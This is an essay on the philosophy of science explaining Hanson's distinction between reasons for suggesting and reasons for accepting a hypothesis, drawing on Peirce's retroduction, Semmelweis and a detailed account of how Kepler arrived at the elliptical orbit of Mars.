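# Hanson's distinction between reasons for suggesting and reasons for accepting a hypothesis

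## The question Hanson was answering

In the philosophy of science, a reason for accepting a hypothesis is a consideration that supports taking it to be true or well established, typically that it has passed a test. A reason for suggesting a hypothesis is a consideration that makes it worth proposing before anyone has tested it. The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued, in a book and several papers between 1958 and 1965, that both sorts of reason exist and differ in kind. Most philosophers of science of his day would have agreed that there are reasons for accepting a hypothesis, but would have left the earlier stages of inquiry to psychologists.

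Hanson (1924–1967) flew fighters for the US Marine Corps in the Second World War and studied at Chicago, Columbia, Oxford and Cambridge. He founded Indiana University's department of history and philosophy of science before moving to Yale in 1963. In his best-known book, *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), he argued that what people observe depends on what they already believe. He died at 42 when the plane he was flying crashed in fog.

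Hanson (1965) began *The Idea of a Logic of Discovery* by asking whether a logic of discovery exists, and reported that the approved answer seemed to be no. He quoted Karl Popper, Hans Reichenbach and R. B. Braithwaite, who had all given that answer.

### Discovery and justification

Reichenbach belonged to the logical empiricists, a movement that used modern logic to analyse scientific knowledge. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) argued that epistemology, the theory of knowledge, could not be both logically complete and faithful to how people think, because people's thoughts are vague, fluctuate, and skip steps that a complete argument would need. He therefore left the description of actual thinking to psychology. Epistemology would instead build what he called a rational reconstruction, which replaces the actual steps between a thinker's starting point and conclusion with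 a chain of justifiable ones.

Reichenbach illustrated the distinction with the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. The mathematician may have drawn figures, tried a few numbers and given up twice before finding it. The published proof omits all of this and is no weaker for it. Reichenbach called the way a thinker arrives at an idea the *context of discovery*, and the way the idea can be logically supported the *context of justification*.

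The names date from that book, as Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, but the idea is much older. A century earlier, William Whewell, the English historian and philosopher of science, had set apart the "happy thought" that begins a discovery, and he believed there could be no rule for it. He did not consider it a wild guess, though, and compared the fact that prompts a discovery to the spark that fires a gun already loaded and pointed.

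The distinction itself is unobjectionable, but philosophers drew a troublesome conclusion from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes how they used the two contexts to limit the scope of philosophy of science. They argued that philosophy of science sets norms, and that having a new idea is an intuitive act to which no norms apply. They concluded that philosophy of science deals only with justification, and that discovery belongs to the empirical study of scientists. Reichenbach's own view was less neat, since he also gave epistemology a descriptive task and required its reconstructions to correspond to actual thinking. He also conceded that known facts can support a theory nobody has yet tested.

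In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup (2017) writes that many philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s denied that there was anything of normative interest to say about generation (producing a hypothesis nobody had formulated before) or pursuit (spending time and resources on a hypothesis without yet accepting it). He names Hanson, Mary Hesse and Thomas Kuhn among those who began to challenge that view.

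Popper had put the denial most bluntly. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934 in German, 1959 in English), he wrote that the act of conceiving a theory seemed to him "neither to call for logical analysis nor to be susceptible of it". He distinguished questions of fact from questions of validity. How somebody comes to have a new idea, such as a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a question of fact that may interest psychologists. Logic deals with questions of validity, such as whether a statement can be justified, whether it is testable, and whether it contradicts other statements. Somebody must formulate a statement before anyone can ask these questions about it, so logical analysis can begin only once the idea exists.

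Popper went further, saying that in his opinion there is no logical method of having new ideas and every discovery contains "an irrational element". He cited Einstein, who had said that no logical path leads to the most universal laws of physics. Popper added that his book's arguments did not depend on this stronger opinion.

The argument from validity establishes less than it seems to, because it shows only that nobody can examine a statement before someone has formulated it. After the statement is formulated but before it is first tested, a colleague can examine it and may well ask why anyone should propose it rather than something else. The person who proposed it might mention a dream, or might mention facts that bear on the matter. An answer that gives such facts seems to be the kind that can be good or bad.

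### Summaries and guesses

Hanson had two accounts of scientific laws in his sights. They disagree about nearly everything, and neither has much room for that colleague's question.

The older account is induction by enumeration, on which a law is a summary of cases. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American logician and working scientist from whom Hanson took a great deal, gave an everyday example in *Kinds of Reasoning*. He imagined boarding a ship loaded with coffee and sampling perhaps a hundred beans, taken from the top, middle and bottom of bags in every part of the hold. He concludes that the whole cargo has about the same value per bean as his sample. On the enumerative account, we arrive at laws of nature in the same way. An observer sees one white swan after another and concludes that all swans are white.

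Popper objected that such conclusions lack justification. However many white swans people have seen, the next may be black. A general principle that justified the step from "many" to "all" would also be a universal statement. If it were based on experience, it would need a further principle of induction, and so on without end.

Induction has another weakness that matters more for Hanson's question, and it would remain even if Popper's objection had an answer. The man in the hold already knows that he is looking for the value of the beans, and he samples accordingly. Peirce wrote that all induction can do is "ascertain the value of a ratio", and somebody has to pick that ratio first. The conclusion also introduces nothing that was missing from the cases, so observations of swans and their colours lead only to a conclusion about swans and their colours. Many of the most prized hypotheses in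 science concern things that do not appear in the observations they explain.

In the rival account, the hypothetico-deductive method, a scientist starts by guessing a hypothesis, then deduces consequences from it and checks them by observation. If a consequence turns out false, the hypothesis or another statement used in the deduction is false. If the consequences hold, the scientist keeps the hypothesis for the time being. Popper called such a hypothesis "corroborated" but refused to call it even probable.

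Ignaz Semmelweis's work in a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s is a standard example. Childbed fever was killing far more women in the hospital's First Division than in its Second. One respected explanation was "epidemic influences", vague changes in the atmosphere that spread over whole districts. If that were right, the fever should have been about equally common in both divisions and in the surrounding city. But the divisions differed, and there was hardly a case in Vienna outside the hospital. Semmelweis later hypothesized that doctors and medical students were carrying matter from corpses on their hands from the autopsy room to the ward. If so, washing their hands in a solution that destroyed the matter should reduce the deaths. In 1847 he ordered everyone to wash in chlorinated lime, and the death rate fell sharply.

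This version of the story leaves out why Semmelweis suspected corpses, and he had a reason before anybody washed. His colleague Jakob Kolletschka had died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and the illness had run much the same course as childbed fever. Doctors and students who worked in the First Division also dissected bodies, while the midwives who staffed the Second did not. On a strict hypothetico-deductive account, all of this is only biography, because the washing would have tested the hypothesis just as well if Semmelweis had picked it at random.

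The result of the hand-washing test did not depend on where the idea came from, and that is the strength of the account. But Semmelweis first had to choose hand-washing from countless possible hypotheses. Popper did describe some checks that come before any experiment, such as whether a hypothesis is consistent, whether it has empirical content, and whether it would be an advance on existing theories if it survived testing. The hypothesis that the fever struck women whose grandmothers had been left-handed passes all of these checks, yet no one would have spent time testing it. Semmelweis did test some unlikely ideas. He had women in the First Division give birth lying on their sides, and he got the priest who brought the last sacrament to come by another route and without his bell, in case the fright of seeing and hearing him was killing patients. Odd as these ideas look now, each concerned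 something that differed between the two divisions, so he was not choosing blindly.

A defender of the method can reply that scientists do choose, and that how they choose is a fact about them. Braithwaite took this position in a passage Hanson quoted, saying that such questions involve the psychology of individual thinkers and the sociology of thought, and are not the concern of the philosopher of science. The reply is fair when scientists choose out of habit or fashion, but it does not cover a scientist who chooses for a reason that other scientists can examine and judge strong or weak.

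### Peirce's third kind of reasoning

Peirce thought that such choosing had a logic. Beside deduction and induction he set a third kind of reasoning, which he called at various times hypothesis, abduction and *retroduction*. The last was the word Hanson preferred: it means reasoning back from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Peirce gave its form in a lecture of 1903. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* reprints the schema, which has three lines and runs, with slight changes of wording:

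1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. But if A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Semmelweis's case fits Peirce's schema. The surprising fact (C) is that women die much more often in one division than in the other, under the same roof. If doctors were carrying something deadly from the autopsy room (A), we would expect this difference, so there is reason to suspect that they are. Peirce meant this conclusion to be weak. It justifies only a suspicion, which is a reason to investigate further.

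Burks (1946), in *Peirce's Theory of Abduction*, explains that the later Peirce treated abduction, deduction and induction as stages of a single inquiry. Abduction proposes a hypothesis because it would account for the facts, deduction derives testable consequences from it, and induction tests them. The last two stages are close to the hypothetico-deductive method. Popper saw the first stage as only a psychological event, whereas Peirce saw it as an inference.

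Peirce wrote in *The Three Cotary Propositions* that the abductive suggestion "comes to us like a flash", as an act of insight, though an extremely fallible one. In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, he even raised the objection against his own view that new conceptions may arise in a way that puts the rules of logic "at defiance". This raises the question of how he could call the process reasoning.

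Burks finds the answer in Peirce's definition of reasoning as thinking under conscious control. A person reasons when he deliberately adopts a conclusion because he sees that it follows from what he already knows by a principle he approves of. If the premises merely cause him to believe something, he is not reasoning, however sound the belief may be. On this definition, a person who adopts a hypothesis for trial because he sees that it would account for the surprising fact is reasoning, and others can criticise how well he does it. Burks adds that trial and error alone could not explain how people come to know anything, because the supply of hypotheses for any problem is unlimited. Peirce believed that human beings have some natural knack for guessing right, and Burks suggests that a logic of abduction would turn this knack into a conscious method. Peirce left only fragments of such a method,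 including the advice to test simple hypotheses before complex ones.

In a 1934 review of Peirce's papers, which Burks quotes, Braithwaite judged that Peirce's account differed from the orthodox one only verbally, in whether one calls an act of insight "reasoning". But retroduction involves more than the act of insight, because the second line of the schema, that C would be a matter of course if A were true, can be checked without testing A. The hypothesis about left-handed grandmothers fails this check, because nothing suggests that the two divisions differed in that respect. Critics of the schema have written a good deal about how much the check is worth.

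Peirce's favourite example was Johannes Kepler's discovery, in the early seventeenth century, that Mars moves in an ellipse. John Stuart Mill had held that Kepler merely described the planet's observed positions and drew no inference. Peirce answered that Mill could never have read Kepler's book. Kepler had only the apparent places of Mars in the sky, as seen from a moving earth, and had to infer its orbit in space from them. Peirce called the result the greatest piece of retroductive reasoning ever performed. He also claimed that, because Kepler had a sound motive for each change he made to his theory, the final orbit stood on a "totally different logical footing" from one guessed at random that happened to fit the observations. This claim is stronger than the schema needs, because it concerns the standing of a hypothesis that already fits the observations, as well as whether it was wise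 to propose it.

Hanson revived Peirce's retroduction, gave the schema his own form, and also made Kepler his main example. He also restated what the dispute was about. He quoted Reichenbach's remark that philosophy of science cannot be concerned with one thing but only with another, and identified the two in square brackets as "reasons for suggesting hypotheses" and "reasons for accepting hypotheses". Reichenbach himself had contrasted how a thinker finds an idea with how the idea can be supported, and finding an idea may include dreams, luck and much else that is not a reason. Hanson's terms leave these out, so one can accept Popper's claim that discovery contains an irrational element and still ask the narrower question of whether there can be good reasons to propose a hypothesis that are not yet reasons to accept it.

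## What the distinction says, and how Hanson revised it

Hanson revised his answer to this narrower question over about seven years. He gave the first version in 1958, in *Patterns of Discovery* and the paper "The Logic of Discovery". In 1960 he narrowed his claim in "More on 'The Logic of Discovery'", a reply to a critic. "Is There a Logic of Scientific Discovery?" (1960–61) rebuilt the distinction around types of hypothesis, and he repeated that version in much the same words in *The Idea of a Logic of Discovery* (1965).

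Matthew Lund traces this history in his introduction to Hanson's *What I Do Not Believe, and Other Essays*, which reprints the 1965 paper. According to Lund, Hanson gradually moved from the idea of a logical method for arriving at worthwhile hypotheses to the more modest idea that logic can help to analyse how plausible an untested hypothesis is.

### The claim of 1958

A reason for suggesting a hypothesis makes it "a plausible conjecture", a phrase Nyrup quotes from Hanson's 1958 paper. Even in 1958, Hanson denied that anyone could write a manual to help scientists make discoveries, but he complained that philosophers had left everything that comes before testing a hypothesis to "intuition, hunches, and other imponderables".

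Hanson argued that the two sorts of reason differ in type because reasons for suggesting a hypothesis could never establish it by themselves. Suppose an astronomer of Kepler's time is satisfied that Mars moves in an ellipse, and suggests that Jupiter does too. Her reason is that both are planets and resemble each other in other ways. This is a good reason to try an ellipse for Jupiter before trying other shapes. But she cannot claim to know the shape of Jupiter's orbit until someone compares the ellipse with Jupiter's observed positions.

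Hanson's argument needs the stronger claim that no quantity of reasons for suggesting a hypothesis would ever be enough to accept it. One coffee bean could never establish the value of a whole cargo, yet it is the same type of evidence as a hundred beans, which might. The stronger claim is fairly plausible for Jupiter, because further resemblances between the planets do not seem to replace looking at Jupiter itself, but critics have denied that it holds in general.

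Hanson also admitted in 1965 that a scientist's reasons for proposing a hypothesis may sometimes be the same as the reasons for later accepting it. So the distinction has to lie in whether a fact is supposed to justify proposing the hypothesis or believing it, and Hanson cannot have meant that each fact can justify only one of the two.

### Schon's comment and Hanson's concession

The American philosopher Donald Schon raised a different objection in *Comment on Mr. Hanson's "The Logic of Discovery"* (1959). He pointed out that Hanson seemed to be discussing two subjects at once: the reasons a scientist has for suggesting a hypothesis, and the process by which the scientist thinks it up.

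Hanson had invited the criticism by presenting retroduction as an account of how scientists "catch" their hypotheses, which sounds like a description of the process. He had also attacked his rivals for giving a poor account of where hypotheses come from.

Semmelweis's case shows why how someone arrives at a hypothesis needs to be separated from the reasons for suggesting it. Suppose the thought of matter from corpses had come to him in a dream, a week before his colleague Kolletschka died. The dream would be part of how he arrived at the hypothesis, but no reason for suggesting it. Kolletschka's illness would still have been an excellent reason for suggesting it to the other doctors, even though it had played no part in producing the idea.

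As Nyrup recounts the exchange, Hanson conceded in 1960 that he had been unclear and said that he wanted to give an account only of the reasons.

This concession made his position easier to defend, but it also made the phrase "logic of discovery" misleading. Readers may take "discovery" to mean the moment when an idea arrives, and Hanson had given up trying to provide an account of that moment. The phrase fits an older usage better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers before the 1930s used "discovery" broadly, for successful scientific inquiry as a whole.

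Coming to see a hypothesis as reasonable can be a large part of a scientist's achievement. On Davey's reading of Hanson in *What Is Kuhn's Problem?* (2022), this was Kepler's accomplishment with the elliptical orbit, and it took years of calculation and the failure of simpler hypotheses. Davey argues that merely having the idea was not the accomplishment, since it could have occurred to anyone with enough mathematics. Kepler seems to have had it early and set it aside. Davey adds that a reasonable conjecture still needs confirming and may turn out false. A scientist can therefore be right to suggest a hypothesis that later fails its tests.

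### The schema for a single hypothesis

In *Patterns of Discovery*, Hanson gave retroduction a form close to Peirce's. With slight changes of wording, it runs:

1. Someone observes a surprising phenomenon, P.
2. P would be explicable as a matter of course if H were true.
3. So there is reason to think that H is true.

Hanson's schema differs from Peirce's mainly in its conclusion. Peirce concluded that there is reason to *suspect* that the hypothesis is true, whereas Hanson concluded that there is reason to *think* so. This change causes trouble for Hanson because he explained reasons for accepting a hypothesis as reasons for thinking it true. By his own definition, then, his schema yields a reason for accepting H, though perhaps a weak one. He needed a conclusion about whether to propose H.

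Not every hypothesis that fits the schema's second line deserves to be proposed. Hanson put two further conditions on a good explanatory hypothesis, each of which rules out something the schema would otherwise allow.

The hypothesis must supply a pattern that makes the facts intelligible. A table of every recorded position of Mars would let an astronomer derive each position, but would leave the planet's motion as puzzling as before. An orbit connects the positions, so that each makes sense in light of the others. In a passage Davey quotes, Hanson wrote that Kepler's heap of calculations and distances eventually came together in a "geometrically intelligible pattern".

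Hanson illustrated what he meant by a pattern with a picture that looks like a jumble of black and white patches until the viewer finds the face of Christ in it. Davey describes guessing that one patch was an eye, seeing that nothing could then be the nose, and trying again. Finding the face, which is not itself another patch, allows the viewer to identify one patch as an eye and another as a nose.

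Hanson drew a corresponding distinction between two sorts of statement. Lund, in *Can Frames Solve the Problem of Theory-Laden Observation?*, calls them pattern statements, which concern how a whole area of phenomena is ordered, and detail statements, which make empirical claims that assume a given pattern. For example, "Mars follows some closed curve around the sun" would be a pattern statement, and "Mars reaches a certain point of the curve on a certain night" would be a detail statement. In Hanson's view, scientists test both against observation, but in different ways.

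The other condition is that the hypothesis may not rest on the feature it is meant to explain. Hanson's example was chlorine, a green gas. Saying that chlorine is green because its atoms are green satisfies the second line of the schema, since a gas made of green atoms would be green as a matter of course. But it leaves unexplained why the atoms are green. A real explanation has to appeal to something other than greenness, such as which wavelengths of light the gas absorbs.

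Whether a hypothesis meets this condition depends on exactly what someone found surprising, so the first line of the schema has to state that precisely. For example, green dye is a good explanation of a green curtain if the question is how this curtain came to differ from the white one beside it, and it fails only if the question is what makes anything green.

### From one hypothesis to a type

In "Is There a Logic of Scientific Discovery?" Hanson gave a different version of the schema. Again with slight changes of wording, it runs:

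1. Someone encounters surprising phenomena p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.
2. These would not be surprising if a hypothesis of H's type held. They would follow as a matter of course from something like H, which would explain them.
3. So there is good reason to elaborate a hypothesis of H's type, and to propose it as one that might explain the phenomena.

The new conclusion no longer mentions truth. It justifies a scientist in working on a family of hypotheses and proposing one of them, but not in believing any of them or ceasing to look elsewhere. It can be correct even if the family contains hundreds of hypotheses and nearly all of them are false.

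Hanson used Kepler to illustrate the choice between types of hypothesis. When Kepler could not fit a circle to the motions of Mars, he had reason to look among non-circular closed curves, even before he knew which curve was right. Hanson contrasted this with some other types of hypothesis, such as one attributing the speed of Mars to its colour, which Kepler would have thought it unreasonable even to begin developing.

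The colour hypothesis, like the one about left-handed grandmothers, fails at the second line of the schema, because nothing Kepler knew about colour suggested that it could make a planet's motion a matter of course. This judgement depends on background knowledge. If astronomers had found that lamps speed up when painted red, the colour of Mars would have been worth considering as an explanation of its motion.

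Hanson now thought that the distinction could survive only if it concerned types of hypothesis. In the paper of 1960–61, and again in 1965, he started from the familiar contrast between reasons for accepting a hypothesis H and reasons for suggesting H in the first place. He then replaced it with a more guarded contrast between reasons for accepting a particular, minutely specified hypothesis and reasons for suggesting that the successful hypothesis, whatever its details, will be of one kind rather than another.

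Hanson called the older version of the distinction, which he attributed to Aristotle, Peirce and himself, "vague, ambiguous and even incoherent". In his own case, the criticism applies to what he wrote before the 1960–61 paper.

The advantage of this change is that reasons for suggesting can guide the search for a hypothesis. On the older version, they seem to come only after the creative work is over, because nobody can have reasons for suggesting a particular hypothesis until somebody has formulated it. But someone can have reasons for suggesting a type of hypothesis before anyone has formulated the successful hypothesis of that type. For example, a doctor with good reason to think that a patient has an infection knows which tests to order, although she cannot yet name the microbe.

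Hanson's best example in the 1965 paper is Newton's law of gravitation. He dated the full law to 1687, but thought Newton could already have given good reasons in 1665 for expecting a law of the inverse-square kind, in which the force falls off with the square of the distance. Hanson gave the reasoning in a footnote, using two formulas. For a planet moving steadily in a circle, let *r* be the distance from the sun, *T* the time of one revolution and *F* the force on each unit of the planet's mass. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

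- A formula that Hanson credited to the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens gives F ∝ r/T².
- Kepler's third law, which relates the planets' periods to their distances, gives T² ∝ r³.
- Putting r³ in place of T² gives F ∝ r/r³, which is 1/r².

The result narrows the search a great deal but leaves most of the law open. It does not settle whether the force acts between all bodies or only between the sun and the planets, how it depends on their masses, or whether the same rule holds for elliptical orbits. Still, anyone who knew the two formulas would have had a definite reason to work on inverse-square laws before, say, inverse-cube ones.

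The example is unusually favourable to Hanson because "inverse-square law" has an exact meaning. Other types of hypothesis are harder to define. An ellipse is a non-circular closed curve, an oval and a section of a cone, and a reason for suggesting one of these families need not be a reason for suggesting another. Hanson gave no rule for deciding which hypotheses belong together, so his distinction is clearest where the grouping already exists in the science.

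The schema for types and the guarded distinction do not quite match, either. The schema ends with a reason to *elaborate* a type of hypothesis, whereas the distinction concerns reasons to *expect* that the successful hypothesis will be of that type. Someone can have the first kind of reason without the second. A mechanic who expects the fault to be in the motor may still have good reason to start with hypotheses about the fuse, because checking it takes ten seconds.

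The guarded distinction also turns a reason for suggesting a hypothesis into a reason for believing that the answer lies within a certain family. In the 1965 paper, Hanson reported the philosopher Herbert Feigl's view that reasons for suggesting and reasons for accepting differ only in degree. The guarded distinction is more vulnerable to that objection than the schema is.

### The same route in opposite directions

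Much of the 1965 paper compares retroduction with hypothetico-deductive testing. Hanson let A, B and C stand for initial conditions, which are undisputed facts about the situation, and D for a statement of something observed. A scientist who tests a hypothesis H starts with A, B, C and H, deduces D, and checks whether D is true. A scientist who reasons retroductively starts with D, an anomaly that the accepted theory did not lead her to expect. She takes A, B and C for granted and looks for an H that would yield D when added to them. Hanson conceded at the outset that both kinds of reasoning meet the same standard of success, since each succeeds only if D follows from A, B, C and H.

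Hanson compared this with two exercises that a logic teacher might set. In one, the teacher gives the students three premises and asks them to derive a theorem. In the other, she gives them the theorem and asks for three premises from which it follows. She marks both exercises by checking that the premises entail the theorem, although the students have to do quite different things to complete them.

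Hanson gave the discovery of Neptune as one of his examples of retroduction. Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked back from the discrepancy to the position of an unseen planet that would account for it. Hanson counted the discovery of the neutrino as another example. He thought the discoveries of Pluto and the antiproton fitted the other description better, because in those cases scientists derived the consequences of an accepted theory and tested them.

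Pluto is a doubtful example because Percival Lowell, who began the search that led to its discovery, also started from apparent irregularities in the motion of Uranus. A single investigation usually contains reasoning in both directions, so applying Hanson's labels to its steps is safer than applying them to whole discoveries.

Someone who accepts all this may still object that the difference is merely psychological. If logic judges both arguments by the same standard, the direction in which a person thinks doesn't matter to logicians. Hanson tried to answer this objection by showing that the two directions can produce different results. A person who reasons downwards from consistent premises will reach only conclusions that are consistent with one another, but reasoning upwards can lead to premises that contradict one another. For example, "John is male" follows from "John is a bachelor"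 and also from "John is a married uncle", but those two statements cannot both be true.

Hanson himself raised an objection to this and called it "extremely potent". Both descriptions entail that John is male only because each includes his being male. They conflict over whether he is married, which plays no part in either deduction.

He replied that in real theories the conflicting parts do contribute to explanation. When light passes from air into water it bends, and the sines of the angles on either side of the surface have a fixed ratio. Physicists could derive this law from the theory that light is a wave and from the theory that it is a stream of particles. In the wave theory light slows down as it enters the water, and in the particle theory it speeds up. According to Hanson, deriving the fixed ratio does not immediately require either claim about speed, but a full explanation of the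 bending will sooner or later involve one of them.

The reply establishes that one surprising fact can lead back to rival theories, and that finding a hypothesis is a different problem from drawing out its consequences. But Hanson needed more than this, because entailment can show that a proposed answer would work without ranking it against the many others that would. If all that matters is whether the law about the sines follows, the law is no better a reason for suggesting waves than for suggesting particles. Similarly, "John is male" follows from "John is the king of Norway", but nobody would suggest that John is the king of Norway just because he is male.

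A scientist working backwards therefore needs another reason to prefer one type of hypothesis to another. At the end of the paper Hanson named analogy, symmetry, simplicity and elegance. He insisted that appeals to them have "a rational function" in discovery, and complained that philosophers had left psychologists and historians to describe these appeals.

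## How Kepler reached the ellipse, and whether it fits Hanson's account

Hanson's main example was Kepler's attempt, from 1601 to 1605, to work out the path of Mars. Kepler used the observations of Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer he had briefly assisted in Prague, and published the results in 1609 as *Astronomia nova* ("New Astronomy"). Most astronomical treatises of the time presented only a finished theory, but Kepler also described his false starts. The book does not present his steps in quite the order he took them, which affects how much a philosopher can prove from it.

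### Why Kepler measured from the Sun

Copernicus put the Sun near the middle of the planets, but he and Tycho both measured the planets' orbits from the "mean sun", an empty point at the centre of the Earth's orbit. Kepler departed from this practice in his first book, *Mysterium cosmographicum* (1596), before he met Tycho. Boccaletti (2001) explains in *From the Epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's Ellipse* that Kepler thought the source of the planets' motion had to lie in the body of the Sun, and that distances from an imaginary point could not serve his purpose.

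Planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it, and their longer paths explain only part of the extra time. Kepler inferred that the Sun's power to move a planet weakens with distance. He applied the same idea to a single planet, expecting it to slow down as it moved away from the Sun.

Tycho saw no reason to switch from the mean sun to the true Sun, because his theory already gave good positions. The lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), from a Tufts University course on the Newtonian revolution, set out Kepler's reply. Astronomers had tested their theories mainly at opposition, when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars. The choice makes little difference then, but elsewhere in the orbit it can shift the apparent position of Mars by more than a degree. So Tycho's good positions did not show that he had chosen the right point.

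The change soon helped Kepler explain the latitudes of Mars, its distances north or south of the plane of the Earth's orbit. Ptolemy and Copernicus had needed complicated variations in the tilt of Mars's orbit to account for these. Kepler let the plane of the orbit pass through the true Sun and found that a constant tilt of 1°50′ was enough. In Hanson's terms, the physical argument was a reason for suggesting a type of theory in which everything is measured from the Sun's body, and the latitudes then provided a test of it.

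### Good directions and wrong distances

Kepler's first full theory of Mars was of a traditional kind, in which the planet moved on a circle whose centre was some way from the Sun. Its speed varied so that it would look constant from a third point, the equant, on the other side of the centre. All three points lay on the line of apsides, which joins the planet's farthest point from the Sun (the aphelion) to its nearest (the perihelion). Ptolemy, who introduced the equant in the second century, had put the centre exactly halfway between the other two points, but Kepler worked out its position from observations.

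Kepler worked from oppositions because Mars then lies in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun, whatever its distance. He calculated twelve of them and used four to fix the theory. No direct method existed for solving the equations, so he used trial and error and needed seventy attempts. He then checked the result against the other eight. The average error was about 50 arcseconds and the largest was 2′12″. (An arcminute, written ′, is a sixtieth of a degree, and an arcsecond, written ″, is a sixtieth of an arcminute.) Tycho's observations were uncertain by about two arcminutes, so Kepler could hardly have hoped for a better fit.

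The theory was false, even though it had passed all eight of its tests and so had done very well on a simple hypothetico-deductive view. It put the centre of Mars's orbit a little more than six-tenths of the way from the Sun to the equant. When Kepler calculated the distance of Mars from the Sun by triangulation, the centre came out near the halfway point, where Ptolemy had put it. If the Sun and the equant are 0.185 of the circle's radius apart, the theory put the centre about 0.113 from the Sun, while the distances put it at about 0.093. Moving the centre to the halfway point corrected the distances but made the directions wrong by as much as 8′.

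Eight arcminutes is about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Astronomers had traditionally been content with an accuracy of ten arcminutes, and with poorer observations Kepler would have had no reason to reject his theory. But he trusted Tycho's figures and refused to attribute the discrepancy to them. He concluded that the path was not a circle, or that there was no fixed equant, or both. Although he knew his first theory was false, he kept it as a "vicarious", or substitute, hypothesis and used it from then on to calculate the direction of Mars from the Sun on any date.

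The 8′ error was a failed test, but it was not yet much of a reason for suggesting a non-circular orbit, because the equant was just as suspect as the circle. Kepler dropped the equant first, although the error is sometimes treated as the moment when he gave up the circle. It had always seemed to him physically absurd that a planet should regulate its speed by an empty point.

### From the Earth's orbit to the area rule

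Kepler's physics had led him to expect that a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun, and he replaced the equant with this rule. But since Hipparchus, in the second century BC, astronomers had described the relative annual motion of the Earth and the Sun as uniform about the centre of its circle. If they were right, the Earth did not speed up near the Sun as the rule required.

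To check this, Kepler compared observations of Mars taken 687 days, or one Martian year, apart. Mars had returned to the same place but the Earth had not, so he could use Mars as a fixed point to triangulate the Earth's positions. The results were scattered, but they all put the centre of the Earth's orbit roughly halfway between the Sun and the equant. Kepler settled on a distance of 0.018 between the centre and the Sun, half of Tycho's 0.03584. The Earth did speed up near the Sun, like the other planets.

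To use the new speed rule, Kepler had to divide the orbit into one-degree steps and add up the planet's distances from the Sun. He then noticed that the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet gave nearly the same answer with much less work. This is the *area rule*, now called Kepler's second law, which states that the line sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Kepler adopted it as an approximation. For the Earth, it agreed with Tycho's theory of the Sun to within 34″.

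### Inside the circle

Kepler now put Mars on a circle with its centre at the halfway point, applied the area rule, and compared the directions with those of the vicarious hypothesis. They agreed at the aphelion, the perihelion and the sides of the orbit. At the octants, about 45° from the line of apsides, they disagreed by 8′21″ one way and 8′1″ the other. These errors are about as large as the earlier one but come from a different theory. The calculated planet spent too much time near the sides of its orbit and too little near the ends. Since time was proportional to area, the orbit needed less area at the sides.

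The distances also favoured a narrower orbit. *Mars' Orbit is Not a Circle*, from Kepler's Discovery, reproduces a comparison from chapter 41, in units that make the Earth's distance from the Sun 100,000. For three positions of Mars, the circle required distances of 166,605, 163,883 and 148,539. Kepler's triangulations had given 166,225, 163,100 and 147,750. The circle's distances were too long by 380, 783 and 789.

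These differences partly reflect the wrong size of Kepler's circle, not only the shape of the orbit. The circle gave a distance of 166,605, but Kepler later found that Mars is only 166,510 from the Sun at aphelion, its farthest point. After several more calculations, he estimated that the orbit came in at the sides by about 800 parts in 152,500, with a possible error of 100 to 200 parts.

Kepler's working notes show that when he first did the comparison, he thought he had made a mistake. He later called the circular path his "first error" and complained that it had wasted more of his time because every philosopher endorsed it.

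This is the step that Hanson's account of types describes best. The circle had failed its test because the observed positions of Mars lay inside it at the sides, which gave Kepler a reason for suggesting a closed curve that touched the circle at both ends and fell inside it between them.

### The oval

The ellipse was the best-known curve of this type, but Kepler did not propose it, apparently because he could not think of a physical cause that would make a planet follow one. He started from a mechanism instead. Astronomers had long known that a planet can trace an off-centre circle by riding on a small circle, an epicycle, whose own centre travels round the Sun. The planet must turn on the epicycle in step with the epicycle's motion round the Sun. Kepler supposed that the Sun's varying force drove the epicycle round unevenly, while the planet turned on it at a steady rate. The two motions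 then fell out of step, which drew the planet inside the off-centre circle.

Holder (2011), in *Kepler's Differential Equations*, shows how far the planet moves inwards. If the large circle has a radius of 1, the epicycle has a radius of *e*, the eccentricity, which is about 0.0926 for Mars. By the area rule, Mars takes longer than a quarter of its period to get from the aphelion to the side of its orbit. In that extra time it turns on the epicycle by about *e* radians too much (a radian is about 57°). This moves it inwards by the epicycle's radius times the angle, which is *e* × *e*, or 0.0926² = 0.0086. Kepler's own figure was 858 parts in 100,000.

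The resulting oval was slightly egg-shaped, with the fatter end at the perihelion. Its areas were very hard to calculate, so Kepler approximated it with an ellipse of nearly the same shape and compared the directions again. They were now wrong by about 8′ at one octant and 7½′ at the other, and these errors were opposite in sign to the circle's. Holder reports that Kepler spent the whole of 1604 trying to save the oval.

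Geometry shows why the errors reversed. If we squeeze a circle towards the line of apsides, so that every height above the line shrinks by the same small fraction, δ, all the areas shrink in the same proportion. The planet therefore still reaches each position along the line at the same time under the area rule, and only its height changes. When the planet is 45° from the line, as seen from the Sun, this changes its direction by about δ/2 radians.

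- For the auxiliary ellipse, δ is 0.0086. The direction changes by 0.0043 radians, or nearly 15′. The circle was wrong by about 8′, so this correction overshoots by almost as much as the circle fell short.
- With half the squeeze, δ is 0.0043 and the direction changes by 7.4′, which removes nearly all of the circle's error.

| Curve | Inward shift at the sides (radius = 1) | Errors in direction at two octants |
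|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | +8′21″ and −8′1″ |
| Auxiliary ellipse | 0.00858 | about −8′ and +7′30″ |
| Final ellipse | 0.00429 | none beyond the accuracy of the data |

The measured distances supported the same conclusion. An inward shift of 800 parts in 152,500, give or take 200, is between 0.0039 and 0.0066 of the radius. The oval's 0.0086 is well outside that range. The range includes 0.0043, but it also includes many other values, and the distances alone would never have led anyone to 0.00429.

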